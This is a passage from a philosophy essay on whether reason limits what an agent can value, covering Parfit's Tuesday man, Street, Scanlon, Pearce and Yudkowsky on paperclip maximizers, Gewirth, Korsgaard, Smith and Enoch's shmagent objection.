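Each row is coherent, but the man changes his mind at midnight. If he has booked the Wednesday operation, he will pay $1 on Monday to move it to Tuesday and another $1 on Tuesday morning to move it back. A Humean who requires coherence over time as well as at each moment can criticize him for this.

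That criticism does not capture Parfit's complaint, however. If the man gives Tuesdays a weight of 0 even when they arrive, his preferences never change and nobody can exploit him this way, but he still prefers agony to mild pain because the agony falls on a Tuesday. The within-a-mile altruist's preferences are also stable unless he moves house. If he gives a weight of 1 to people inside the line and 0.1 to people outside it, he will always rescue one person just inside rather than nine just outside, because 1 is more than 0.9. If these men are irrational, it must be because of what they care about.

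A Humean can answer that all terminal values are arbitrary in this sense, since someone who minds pain on every day of the week has no deeper reason for minding it either. Parfit would reply that the way pain feels is itself a reason to avoid it, whereas the day of the week is not a reason for anything. According to Broome, a moderate Humean needs this kind of judgment but cannot make it. The judgment is very plausible in the case of Tuesdays, but it concerns what is worth caring about, and Parfit did not derive it from anything a Humean already accepts.

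The charge of arbitrariness also doesn't apply to some agents with alien values. A paperclip maximizer doesn't treat equal pains unequally, because it is indifferent to all of them. To call it irrational for ignoring other people's suffering, Parfit would also have needed to claim that rationality requires everyone to care about the needs of others. He mentioned this claim in *Reasons and Persons* but deliberately left it open.

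Birth is much harder to dismiss as an arbitrary line than the mile in Parfit's argument, because it ends the baby's dependence on one woman's body and lets other people look after the child. DonGeddis could borrow Parfit's argument and say that birth only moves a baby from one place to another, but that would leave out both of these changes.

### Street's defense of the Tuesday man

Sharon Street, an American philosopher, replied to Parfit in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She holds that people's reasons depend entirely on what they value, so she has to accept that a coherent Tuesday man may have no reason to avoid pain on a Tuesday. She imagined him in detail to see whether he still seemed irrational. Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out the two versions of the case that Street distinguished.

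In the first version, which is closest to what Parfit wrote, the man is indifferent only to future Tuesdays. When Tuesday begins, he starts to care about the pain he has arranged for himself and regrets arranging it. Street pointed out that he then works against himself. On other days he arranges to suffer on Tuesday if this will spare him a lesser pain later in the week, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the arrangement. It is almost as if a different person took over his body once a week. Readers may dislike what the man does on Monday because he seems to be harming someone against that person's will. This is a moral objection, and it does not show that any of his preferences is irrational.

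In the second version, the man is indifferent to Tuesday's pain before, during and after it. Street called him Indy and described how such a creature might have evolved. On Tuesdays he feels the sensation of pain but does not mind it, like a monk who walks calmly over hot coals. He no longer seems clearly irrational, since he avoids pain only on the days when it bothers him.

Street also had to explain why most readers share Parfit's reaction. According to *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* (Shemmer, 2020), she answers that nearly everyone does care about future pain, either directly or because of a broader concern such as wanting to be happy later. People then generalize too far from their own case and conclude that someone with none of these concerns would still have a reason to avoid the pain.

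Chappell thinks neither version tests Parfit's claim. Suppose Indy is locked in a dungeon and has lost track of time. One day he notices he no longer minds his pain, and infers that it must be Tuesday. His indifference therefore comes before his belief about the date. Since pain feels different to him on Tuesdays, he may be responding to the difference in feeling rather than to the day. An ordinary person would also prefer to schedule a painful operation for a day when it would cause no suffering.

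Chappell proposes a third version in which the man's psychology is the same every day and he cares about Tuesdays as such. Whether pain bothers him now depends on what day he believes it is. If it is Tuesday and he thinks it is Wednesday, he suffers as much as anyone would.

Chappell then offers Indy a choice between two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience. One is on Tuesday and causes intense suffering, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach from the pain. The other is on Wednesday and causes moderate suffering. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is sane, but he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he really is indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and Chappell thinks he seems as irrational as Parfit's original man.

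This reply seems right about Indy. Street made him look reasonable by removing most of what is bad about his pain, so his case can't show that indifference to real suffering is reasonable. But Chappell's third version does not prove that such indifference is irrational. It isolates the preference Parfit had in mind and relies on readers to find it irrational. Chappell himself says that it seems irrational intuitively. Street can still say that the man who chooses Tuesday is merely very strange.

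She could also ask what the man would say while the machine is running. He wants the suffering to stop, but only because he believes it is Wednesday, and he would stop minding if someone told him the date. A Humean who discounts desires based on false beliefs, as Williams did with the man who wanted to drink petrol, would also have to deny that this desire gives him a reason to stop the machine, even while he is in agony. That implication is hard to accept, though it involves no contradiction.

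### Reasons to avoid future agony

Parfit's later book, *On What Matters* (2011), relies on a simpler case than the Tuesday man. Its target is *subjectivism*, the view that all of a person's reasons depend on what that person wants or cares about. Humeans about reasons, including Williams and Street, are subjectivists. Suppose that someone will be in agony next year unless he acts now, and that he doesn't care about this even after thinking clearly about it. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, gives the argument in two premises:

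1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony.
2. Subjectivism can't account for this reason.

If both are true, subjectivism is false. Sobel notes that this is the only one of Parfit's arguments against subjectivism that Parfit called "decisive".

Street rejects the first premise. David Sobel, himself a subjectivist, accepts it and rejects the second. He argues that agony is by definition a state that a person dislikes, and he counts disliking something as a kind of desire. Anyone in agony next year will therefore have a desire-based reason to make it stop. Sobel adds that someone who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to make it easier to get. If Sobel is right, the man has a reason to act now, even though nothing he currently wants supports it.

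Shemmer, another subjectivist, objects that Sobel's principle needs a defense and that his defense is circular. Sobel says that people who follow the principle serve their own concerns, but the question is whether a person should count future concerns as well as present ones. The fact that the future self is the same person doesn't settle this, just as the fact that a birthday ten years from now is someone's own doesn't give them a reason to celebrate it today.

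The principle also has odd consequences. Yonatan Shemmer imagines that he will one day lose all his intellectual interests and care only about getting rich. If future reasons always transfer to the present, he must start working now for the wealth he will want later, although such a life does not attract him now. Sobel also does not say how much a future reason should weigh. People differ greatly in how much they let next year's needs affect what they do today, and others do not usually consider these differences irrational.

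On the other hand, Shemmer thinks Street's view gives future reasons too little authority. In his example, a careless young hiker jumps between rocks at the edge of a cliff and says he doesn't care at all whether he ends up in a wheelchair. On a view like Street's, he has a reason to be careful only if something he cares about now supports being careful. Subjectivists have several ways to find such support. For example, he may not identify with his urge to take risks, or he may want his future self to do well, whatever that self turns out to want.

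He might also have adopted a policy of being careful because he knew the view from the cliff would tempt him. Shemmer thinks an ordinary policy gives too little protection. In a noisy bar, a drinker who has decided to stop after two glasses can reasonably follow that rule without reconsidering it. But suppose the conversation turns to the merits of such rules, and she has time to think carefully. If she now wants a third glass more than she wants what the rule was meant to protect, a standard subjectivist has to say she should drop the rule.

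Shemmer's solution is to treat some policies like a constitution. Just as an ordinary majority can't pass a law that conflicts with the constitution, certain present desires would not count as grounds for breaking or repealing such a policy, even when the person reconsiders it. He defends this partly by arguing that people often misjudge what they care about. The hiker may sincerely say that his future doesn't matter to him and be wrong. A policy that prevents him from acting on such mistakes would then serve his present concerns.

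This makes it easier for subjectivists to criticize reckless people, but it does not give them Parfit's first premise. Shemmer still bases all reasons on present desires, and he accepts that the reasons people have because of future agony vary in strength and are sometimes absent. On this view, the Tuesday man has no reason to adopt a policy of avoiding pain on Tuesdays unless he has a hidden concern that would support it.

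Parfit answered Street and other critics in the third volume of *On What Matters* (2017). He objected that views like hers confuse two senses in which something can matter. In the first, psychological sense, agony matters *to* a person if that person minds it. Parfit thought that agony also matters in a second sense, because it gives people reasons to care about it whether or not they do. He believed that if things could matter only in the first sense, nothing would really matter, and subjectivism would amount to nihilism. Street accepts that nothing matters in the second sense but denies that this is bad news, because she thinks things matter when people value them.

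These answers explain what Parfit and Street each think is at stake, but neither philosopher shows that the other is mistaken. Parfit can't derive a contradiction from Street's position, and she can't show that his first premise is false. Her best argument against it is that people would believe it even if it were false, since almost everyone wants to avoid agony. Most people find the premise more obvious than any general theory of reasons, and Sobel's willingness to revise subjectivism to keep it is evidence that it doesn't appeal only to Parfit's allies. But Parfit's argument concerns a person's own future agony, so it doesn't establish that everyone has a reason to prevent the agony of others, and it doesn't apply to a machine that can't suffer.

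### Overlooking a reason and being irrational

When Parfit called the Tuesday man irrational, he was claiming both that the man ignores a strong reason to avoid pain on Tuesdays and that ignoring such a reason is irrational. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon accepts claims of the first kind but not the second. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he agrees with Parfit that people can have reasons unrelated to what they want, but he reserves "irrational" for people whose attitudes conflict with their own judgments about what they have reason to do.

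Suppose a woman with a toothache judges that she has every reason to see a dentist but doesn't intend to go. Scanlon would call her irrational. Her brother has the same toothache but sincerely believes that it gives him no reason to do anything. He is wrong about his reasons, and perhaps foolish, but he isn't irrational in Scanlon's sense, because his intentions fit his judgments. The Tuesday man could be like either of them. He is irrational if he judges that Tuesday's agony counts against the operation but remains indifferent, and only mistaken if he sincerely sees nothing in the agony that counts against it.

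*Rationality and Reasons* (Parfit 2001) also distinguishes reasons from rationality, but does so differently. What people have most reason to want depends on the facts, while what it is most rational for them to want depends on their beliefs. Unlike the man who mistook petrol for gin, the Tuesday man can't be excused by a false belief. He believes that the operation will be agonizing, which, if true, gives him a strong reason to avoid it. Parfit therefore counts him as irrational even if he doesn't recognize that reason.

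| Philosopher | Does the Tuesday man have a reason to avoid Tuesday's agony? | Is he irrational if he sincerely sees no such reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Street | Not unless something he values supports it | No, if his values are coherent |
| Scanlon | Yes | No, but he is mistaken |
| Parfit | Yes | Yes |

Parfit and Scanlon disagree largely about the word "irrational". In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit said that he was stretching it to mean "open to rational criticism", and that in its ordinary sense it is an extreme charge, as "wicked" is in morality. Scanlon can agree that the man who doesn't care about his future Tuesdays is open to criticism for missing an important reason. If Parfit gave up the word, he would still hold that the man ought to care about them.

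Scanlon's usage also removes part of the conflict with Humeans. Williams thought it was bluff to call Owen Wingrave irrational for not wanting to join the army, and Scanlon can agree. They still disagree about whether Owen could have a reason to enlist even if nothing he cares about supports enlisting. Choosing different words would not settle that disagreement or the similar one between Street and Parfit about agony.

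If Parfit or Scanlon is right, a person with alien values may be bad at recognizing reasons but could still be excellent at weighing evidence, finding effective means and spotting contradictions. DonGeddis wanted to identify people who can follow an argument wherever it leads, and the Tuesday man might do that very well. We would need evidence that people who fail to recognize reasons also tend to reason badly in other ways before inferring that he reasons badly in general.

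### Pearce and Yudkowsky on understanding suffering

David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, defended a stronger connection between knowledge and values in a 2013 debate with Yudkowsky on LessWrong. He later reprinted his side in *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014). Pearce was responding to a guide to decision theory that used Jane, a woman who chooses a hamburger, as an example of a rational agent. He objected that Jane was irrational because she gave no weight to the cow's much stronger preference not to have its throat cut.

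His first argument was that Jane treats her own point of view as special. Evolution makes each creature feel like the center of the universe, but the world described by science has no center. An ideally rational agent would correct for this illusion and weigh all preferences by their strength, whoever has them. Yudkowsky answered that Jane need not believe anything false about being special. She can describe the world accurately, including the cow's terror, and then choose whatever leads to Jane eating the most burgers.

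Yudkowsky's argument is stronger than Pearce's here. The within-a-mile altruist can admit that a mile is a human convention and still care more about people within that distance. Jane can likewise admit that she is one creature among many and still care mostly about herself. To call her irrational, Pearce needs either a claim about reasons like Parfit's or a further fact that she has failed to grasp.

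Pearce thought there was such a fact, namely what it is like to be the cow. One participant in the discussion wrote that he had enjoyed burning ants to death with a magnifying glass, knowing that they were suffering. Pearce replied that the participant was not representing the ants' experience accurately. He argued that being panic-stricken is not enjoyable, so anyone who feels pleasure at another creature's panic has misrepresented what it feels. He doubted that one could make sense of a being that fully understood extreme distress and was indifferent to it, because he thought that being disturbing is part of what distress is.

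Another participant tested this with an imaginary "Cow Satan", who has lived through the slaughter of cows in simulation, knows more about it than any cow ever did, and still gives cows' preferences a weight of zero. Pearce thought such a being was impossible. He compared fully informed minds to people with mirror-touch synesthesia, who feel a touch themselves when they see someone else touched, and asked why such people don't hurt each other. He accepted that a "narrow" superintelligence might turn cows and humans into paperclips, but only because it would not know what their suffering was like.

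Yudkowsky replied that a paperclip maximizer could know everything about suffering and be unmoved. By knowledge he meant an accurate picture of the world, one that rules out false possibilities and yields correct predictions. A maximizer could work out exactly how pain operates in a human brain, what people will do to avoid it, and why philosophers write papers calling it indescribable. Nothing a suffering person did or said would surprise it. It would not need its own system of pleasure and pain to do this, just as Yudkowsky could understand a paperclip maximizer without wanting paperclips.

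He also applied Pearce's definition of understanding to a conscious maximizer that feels an overwhelming urge to make paperclips. If people can't understand a feeling without being motivated by it in the same way, then nobody understands this creature until they too want to make paperclips above all else. Pearce answered that people could come to crave paperclips only if their brains linked paperclips to pleasure, and that the craving would vanish if a drug blocked the link, whereas agony is bad without being linked to anything else. But he admitted that he had no clear idea what it would be like to value paperclips independently of pleasure and pain.

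Pearce thinks that fully understanding an experience requires having it and feeling its power to motivate, and Yudkowsky disagrees. Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "understand", as several participants complained. Pearce has a point that someone who has never felt pain may be missing something, however well they predict the behavior of people in pain. But what they are missing may not be information that a maximizer would need to make paperclips, so a maximizer could be extremely capable without it.

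Pearce's conclusion would not follow even if the premise were true. A maximizer might simulate a suffering person in such detail that the simulation really suffers. As one participant pointed out, this will not change what the maximizer does unless the simulated feelings affect the part of the system that chooses its actions. Even then, the maximizer might only want to stop feeling them. A nurse who finds her patients' pain unbearable may relieve her own distress by transferring to another ward, without helping the patients.

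The Tuesday man is a problem for Pearce too. He has been in pain on many Tuesdays and minded it each time, so he knows what it is like. If he is possible, a person can fully understand a pain and still not care about it in advance. Pearce could reply that the man has forgotten how bad it was, or fails to imagine it vividly enough, but Parfit's description includes no such failure.

Parfit and Pearce both believed that reason limits what people can sensibly care about, but they disagreed about whether this man could exist. Parfit thought the man could know all the facts and remain indifferent, and that his indifference would be irrational. Pearce thought that knowing all the facts would make him care. If Pearce is right, a well-informed mind will not be indifferent to suffering. Parfit's view allows for minds that know everything about suffering and have strong reasons to care about it, but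 never do.

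## The view that being an agent limits what one can value

Pearce expected knowledge to make a mind care about suffering. Other philosophers argue from the nature of action that anyone who does things for reasons has already accepted certain moral values, whatever else they want. If such an argument worked, it would answer Humeans on their own terms, because an agent with monstrous aims would be in conflict with itself, like the woman at the food bank with her circular preferences.

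Another line of thought is about what counts as valuing something. Some aims may be so strange that even a creature that pursued them vigorously would not really be valuing anything.

### Gewirth's argument from purposes to rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth developed the most ambitious argument from action to morality in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He asked what every agent has to accept from its own point of view, simply because it acts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

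1. I act for purposes of my own.
2. I regard each purpose as good, meaning worth achieving by my own standards.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So I must have freedom and well-being.
5. So other people ought not to interfere with my freedom and well-being, which means that I have a right to them. (Some critics reject this step.)
6. My only ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes.
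7. So all agents have a right to freedom and well-being. (Critics attack this step most often.)

In step 2, "good" means only that the agent thinks something is worth doing, so a burglar regards breaking into houses as good in this sense. Freedom is control over one's own behavior, and well-being covers life, health, food and whatever else an agent needs to succeed. Gewirth's conclusion, which he called the *Principle of Generic Consistency*, is that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of everyone its actions affect, as well as its own.

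The principle also protects people who do not yet act for purposes but will later. On a broad reading, this includes infants and most fetuses, so the principle would not justify drawing a line at birth.

Gewirth's argument limits what agents may do in pursuit of their values more than it limits the values themselves. By this argument, a paperclip maximizer could keep paperclips as its only terminal value, but it would contradict itself if it killed people to get their steel.

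*Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) notes that much criticism has focused on the move to step 7. Gewirth called the right in step 5 "prudential" because each agent claims it only in its own interest. Critics argue that consistency requires the burglar to admit that householders can make the same claim for themselves, but does not require him to act on their claim. He can agree that they have good reason to guard their silver without seeing any reason not to steal it.

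The argument seems to go wrong earlier, with the word "ought" in step 5. If "ought" means only that interference would defeat the burglar's purposes, he can accept step 5, but then step 7 means only that interfering with other people would defeat theirs. If it means instead that other people have a reason to leave him alone, he would have to grant that he has a reason to leave them alone too. But his need for freedom doesn't show that anyone else has a reason to let him have it.

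The philosopher Martin Golding similarly objected to step 5, saying that an agent who looks only to his own interests has no use for the idea of a right. Gewirth answered in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?* that denying the right leads to a contradiction. An agent who denies it must say that other people may take away his freedom, and so that he may be without freedom, but according to step 4 he must have it.

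Golding had foreseen this answer. His agent neither claims the right nor denies it, because he doesn't talk about rights. Gewirth had raised the same objection against himself in his book. He replied with a case in which something threatens the agent's life and the agent can escape only by doing X. If the agent is even minimally rational, he will think "I ought to do X". Gewirth inferred that the agent must also think "I ought to be free to do X", and therefore "Other people ought not to stop me".

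The last inference is doubtful. A tennis player who can win the point only by reaching the net ought to run there, given that she wants to win. She hopes her opponent won't lob the ball over her head, but she doesn't think the opponent ought to refrain. Two shipwrecked sailors swimming toward a plank that will hold only one could take the same attitude, so raising the stakes to life and death does not repair the argument. Even Deryck Beyleveld, who wrote a book in Gewirth's defense, acknowledges "widespread scepticism" about the argument in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights* (2011).

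### Gewirth's principle in a machine

In 2014 the mathematical linguist András Kornai proposed using Gewirth's principle to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. AGI is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can. Kornai thought that a machine that recognized both itself and humans as agents with purposes, and followed the principle, could not violate human rights without contradicting itself. He also wanted someone to translate Gewirth's argument into formal logic so a computer could check it.

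Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, did so with Isabelle, a proof-checking program that verified the whole argument. To make the argument valid, they had to add premises that Gewirth had not stated. One is, roughly, that if an agent necessarily regards something as good, and that thing is possible, then it ought to come about. Another is that whatever ought to be the case also ought to be possible. A third defines interference, so that someone successfully interferes with something exactly when it can no longer happen.

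The check shows that the conclusion follows from the premises. It does not test whether the premises are true, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller did not set out to defend them. The added premise about goodness contains the step that Golding rejected. In their notation, "good" always comes with the name of the agent who regards the thing as good, while "ought" comes with no name. The premise therefore goes from what the burglar regards as good to what ought to happen. Given that premise, the right extends to all agents by logic alone, as Gewirth had said. Anyone unconvinced by step 5 can reject the premise for the same reason.

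Kornai's proposal would need more than a valid proof, because a machine might notice that its plans contradict a principle it is committed to and carry them out anyway, unless its design made it avoid such contradictions. If its designers built it to obey the principle, their design would make it safe whether or not Gewirth's argument was sound. In *Safety without alignment* (2023), Kornai and two colleagues maintained that the principle binds any AGI if Gewirth was right, but described much of their project as a research plan.

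### Korsgaard's argument from valuing anything to valuing humanity

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher who draws on Immanuel Kant, gave a different argument in her 1992 lectures *The Sources of Normativity*. An animal simply acts on its desires, she says, but a person can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to do anything. Her argument can be put in five steps:

1. To act, a person must treat some impulse as a reason.
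2. An impulse is a reason for her only if it fits a "practical identity", meaning a description under which she values herself, such as mother, citizen or Quaker.
3. She could give up any one of these identities, but she can't do without all of them, because she would then have no reason to do anything.
4. She needs such identities because she is human, in the sense of being a reflective creature that needs reasons. So if she values anything, she must value her own humanity.
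5. So she must value the humanity of other people.

In *The Value of Humanity*, Stern (2011) illustrates the first four steps with a father who buys his daughter a toy. He has a reason to buy it because he values being a father. If he asks why he should go on valuing that, he can't answer that fathers make their daughters happy, because making her happy matters to him only as a father. He could appeal to another identity, such as husband, but he could question that one too. Korsgaard thinks the questions stop only at his identity as a human being, which he can't question without exercising it.

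Stern doubts that the questions have to go so far. Suppose somebody tells a loving son to stop visiting his sick mother and become a ruthless city trader. The son knows that with a different upbringing he might not have loved her, but this gives him no reason to doubt that he should. The arguments for becoming a trader would carry weight only if he had already stopped caring about her. He can therefore justify his visits by being a loving son, without appealing to his humanity.

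Stern thinks another version of the argument succeeds if we grant Korsgaard's assumption that nothing has value independently of the people who value it. On that assumption, a slice of chocolate cake is not good in itself. A man can regard eating it as good only because it is good for him, and if he thought his life was worthless, he would have no reason to think benefiting himself mattered. So he must value himself. Because Stern worries that Satan could use the same reasoning to conclude that his own devilish nature has value, he reworks the argument so that it ends with people valuing themselves as rational agents.

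This version still doesn't seem to work against a paperclip maximizer, which treats its own reasoning as a useful tool and would melt itself down if that produced more paperclips. Korsgaard could ask what makes paperclips good, if not that the maximizer cares about them, but the maximizer can pursue them without an answer. Stern reports that the philosopher John Skorupski made a similar point about people, that even if humanity were worthless, there might still be valuable things to do. Gibbard asked why someone could not regard having to make reflective choices as a burden.

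Step 5 has persuaded even fewer philosophers. Korsgaard concedes that consistency alone does not establish it, for the reason Gewirth's critics give. If my humanity makes my desires into reasons for me, then yours makes your desires into reasons for you, and we may still be permanently at odds. She tries to establish the step by arguing that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are.

Korsgaard borrows the comparison from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that nobody could have a language that was impossible in principle to share. A woman who hears someone call her name can't hear it as mere noise. She can keep walking, but then she is ignoring the caller, which she will probably find hard. In Korsgaard's other example, a man is tormenting a stranger, who asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" The man realizes that he would resent it and would think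 his tormentor was obliged to stop. If he can place others under an obligation just by being a person, then so can the stranger.

Skorupski objects that people can understand a reason without sharing it. A chess player knows exactly why her opponent wants to capture her queen, but that gives her no reason to give it up. Korsgaard's examples are good evidence that humans find it hard to ignore one another, but a maximizer might understand a cry for help perfectly and feel no urge to help. Gibbard's coherent Caligula could honestly answer the stranger's question by saying that he would hate it if someone did that to him, but he enjoys the thought of someone else hating it.

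Korsgaard briefly considers alien scientists and expects them to share our concepts of right and good, because anyone who does science must have asked what they ought to believe. She calls them "rational and social beings" and allows that their answers to moral questions may differ from ours. Her conclusion is much weaker than step 5. She also assumes that whoever does science lives in a society, but a single machine could do research by itself.

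### Smith on what fully rational people would want

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the Australian philosopher Michael Smith held that people have reason to do whatever they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. On his account, fully rational people have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and they have made their desires as coherent and unified as possible. Smith claimed that all such people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. He accepted that if they would not, there are no reasons of the kind that people ordinarily talk about.

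Differences in taste are compatible with the convergence Smith describes. He counts a person's preferences as part of their circumstances, so a wine drinker and a beer drinker can agree that someone who prefers wine has reason to go to the wine bar. As evidence for convergence, he points out that moral argument has helped to end disagreements that once seemed permanent, such as the one over slavery.

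In *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* (1999), David Sobel doubted that rational agents would all come to have the same desires. Information and coherence can improve the desires people start with, but there seems to be no reason for people with very different starting desires to end up with the same ones. The coherent Caligula already knows the facts, and his desires fit together. The end of slavery shows what argument can achieve among humans, who start with a great deal in common.

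Another difficulty is that Smith treats a preference for wine as part of a person's circumstances, and a preference for cruelty could be too. Everyone could then agree that a person with Caligula's preferences has reason to be cruel. To prevent this, Smith must say which preferences count as circumstances and which full rationality would remove. Broome's moderate Humean faced much the same problem with Maurice's fear of looking like a coward.

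In later work, Smith tried to derive some shared desires from the nature of agency. He argued that an ideal agent, which is good at learning about the world and satisfying its desires, must want to protect these abilities in itself and in others. This view is close to Korsgaard's and is open to the same objection.

### Enoch's shmagent

*Constitutivism* is the attempt to derive standards from what makes something an action or an agent. The philosopher David Enoch thinks all such attempts fail for the same reason. In *Agency, shmagency* (2006), he grants for the sake of argument that nobody can be an agent without having some particular aim, such as the one Korsgaard describes. He then asks why anyone should be an agent.

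Enoch compares agency to chess. Nobody is really playing chess unless they are trying to checkmate their opponent, and this aim makes some moves better than others. But if the building is about to collapse, the player should not stay to make the best chess move. The standards of chess matter to people only if they have a reason to play. Enoch then imagines a *shmagent*, "a nonagent who is very similar to agents" but lacks the aim that agents must have. When Korsgaard tells the shmagent that it can't be an agent without that aim, it answers that it is perfectly happy as it is.

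Enoch directed this reply at Korsgaard and J. David Velleman, who thinks agents necessarily aim to make sense of what they do. Gewirth and Smith face a similar one. The burglar can say that if being an agent means respecting householders' rights, he would rather be a shmagent. Caligula can say that he doesn't care what he would want if he were fully rational in Smith's sense.

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, answers that agency is unlike chess because every other activity takes place within agency, including deciding whether to stop playing chess. People have to use their agency even to ask whether they should go on being agents. A shmagent who demands reasons and argues about them is therefore already doing what agents do, and can't claim to be indifferent to agency. Enoch disagrees in *Shmagency Revisited* (2011), maintaining that standards built into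 agency could be just as arbitrary as the desires people happen to have.

In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) defends constitutivism differently. He thinks it is a mistake to call agency inescapable, since people escape it whenever they fall asleep. He can leave his office only by doing something in it, such as standing up, but he can still leave. He also thinks that agency would not gain any authority from being inescapable. When someone is falling from a great height and can't stop, it is pointless to ask whether he should be falling.

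Silverstein's own reply depends on who is asking. When an agent asks whether to remain one, the question makes sense, and people face versions of it when they consider taking a nap or throwing themselves on a grenade to save others. The standards of agency can answer it, even if the answer is to stop being an agent. When the asker is supposed to be a nonagent, Silverstein thinks the question makes no sense. Squirrels, for example, do many things but don't act for reasons, so they have no reason to do anything. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, likewise argues that agency can give agents reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent.

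Enoch was not persuaded, and in *Shmagency Revisited* (2011) he maintained that standards built into agency could be just as arbitrary as the desires people happen to have.

Silverstein is right that Enoch can't simply invent a word and assume that shmagents have reasons. But his reply depends heavily on how much agency requires. He says that a creature without the aim that agency requires would be much like an animal that acts on whatever it desires. That isn't true of a paperclip maximizer that compares factory designs and answers objections to them. If the maximizer is an agent, then being an agent doesn't require valuing humanity. If it isn't, it can still do almost everything that agents do, and learning that it isn't an agent would give it no reason to change.

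Silverstein could say that this is a dispute about the nature of action, and that Enoch agreed to accept the constitutivists' views about that. This is a fair reply to Enoch, but not to people who want to know whether an agent with alien values could be rational, since they haven't agreed to accept those views. Constitutivists have to show both that agency requires enough to support morality and that a capable planner must be an agent in this sense. None of the arguments above establishes both.

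### Arguments that would persuade every mind

Yudkowsky went further than Enoch in his LessWrong post *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008). He claimed that for any argument, however convincing it seems to humans, there is a possible mind that would not accept it. Even among minds whose full description fits in a trillion bits, there are 2 to the power of a trillion possible descriptions, so a claim about all such minds has that many chances to be false. A mind is also a physical system, and if one system responds to an argument by accepting the conclusion, another could respond by rejecting it.

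Logic is no exception. In Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts two premises but will not draw the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles persuades it to accept a third premise, that anyone who accepts the first two must accept the conclusion, but the Tortoise still does not draw it. Achilles could add premises forever without changing this, because the Tortoise lacks a disposition to infer, and no premise can supply one.

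In another LessWrong post, *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* (2013), Chris Hallquist argued that Yudkowsky's claim applies to mathematics and science as well as morality, and that Yudkowsky had meant it to. He was replying to readers who thought the claim counted against morality in particular. A mind might reject basic rules of inference, or expect the future to be unlike the past, and no proof or experiment would persuade it otherwise. Few people conclude from this that arithmetic is a matter of taste, and the existence of minds that no moral argument would persuade doesn't show that morality is one either.

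Hallquist's point also helps defend Gewirth and Korsgaard. They claimed that anyone who rejects their conclusions is making a mistake, and this can be true even if some minds never admit it. But a Humean can reply that a paperclip maximizer that expected steel to turn into water tomorrow would have a reason of its own to correct this belief, because the belief would lead it to make fewer paperclips. Rejecting Gewirth's principle would not reduce the number of paperclips it makes, and might increase it.

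This difference is real, but it does not settle the question. A paperclip maximizer with a false belief about a galaxy it can never reach makes no fewer paperclips as a result, but it is still irrational if it holds that belief against the evidence. So an agent can make a mistake in reasoning without doing any worse by its own standards. The defender of moral reasons has to show that ignoring other people's interests is a mistake of this kind. Both sides accept evidence as the standard for beliefs, but there is no equally uncontroversial standard for terminal values.

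### Values that are too strange to be values

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe raised a different doubt about alien values in *Intention* (1957). She imagined a man who says that he wants a saucer of mud but doesn't want it for anything. Anscombe thought that a listener who took him seriously would try to find out what he saw in it. Perhaps the mud symbolizes something, or he enjoys it, or he wants something of his own. She thought that if he rejects every such suggestion and insists that he just wants it, the word "want" no longer means anything.

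Anscombe held that to want something is to see it as good in some way. This is a weak requirement, which people can meet even when they want something evil. In another of her examples, a group of Nazis who are about to die prepare to kill some Jewish children, and one explains that it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour this way. Anscombe thought that he had then explained what good he sees in the killing, so we don't need to ask what it is for.

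Unlike the man with the mud, people on both sides of the argument about infanticide can easily meet her requirement. One side may see good in parents' freedom or in ending a baby's suffering, and the other in protecting someone helpless.

Warren Quinn, an American philosopher, used a similar example against Humeans in *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993). He imagined being in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off, though he doesn't want to hear music, the news or anything else. Quinn could not see how this state gave him even a weak reason to turn on a radio. He concluded that desires don't give people reasons if they are merely tendencies to bring things about, and that a desire gives a reason only when it involves seeing something good in what one desires.

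A Humean could say that the example leaves out most of what desires are like. If silent radios bothered the man, or he looked forward to turning them on, he would seem to have some reason to do it. Schroeder's Humean could add that a reason with almost no weight is easy to mistake for no reason. But the man's reason may come entirely from the discomfort or the anticipation. He would then have a reason to relieve his discomfort, for example, but the tendency to turn on radios would still give him no reason by itself.

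### Interpreting strange minds

The American philosopher Donald Davidson found another limit on strange values by asking how anyone could know what another person thinks. The evidence is the person's behavior, including what they say, and any piece of behavior fits many combinations of belief and desire. A woman who opens an umbrella may want to stay dry and believe it will keep off the rain, or she may want to get wet and believe umbrellas attract rain.

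Davidson thought that to choose between such interpretations, we have to assume that other people are largely reasonable. In *Mental Events* (1970), he wrote that we look for a theory on which a person is consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", as we ourselves judge these things. He did not mean this as advice to be generous, because he thought that if we could find hardly any sense in a creature's attitudes, we would have no grounds for saying it had attitudes at all.

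David Lewis, another American philosopher, made a similar proposal. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he gave an example of a desire we should be reluctant to attribute to anyone: a basic desire to live a long time unless one was born on a Monday, in which case to live for an even number of weeks. Almost everything a person does might fit this desire as well as it fits an ordinary desire for long life, so behavior alone may not rule it out. Lewis thought a presumption in favor of the more reasonable desire helps determine what the person wants.

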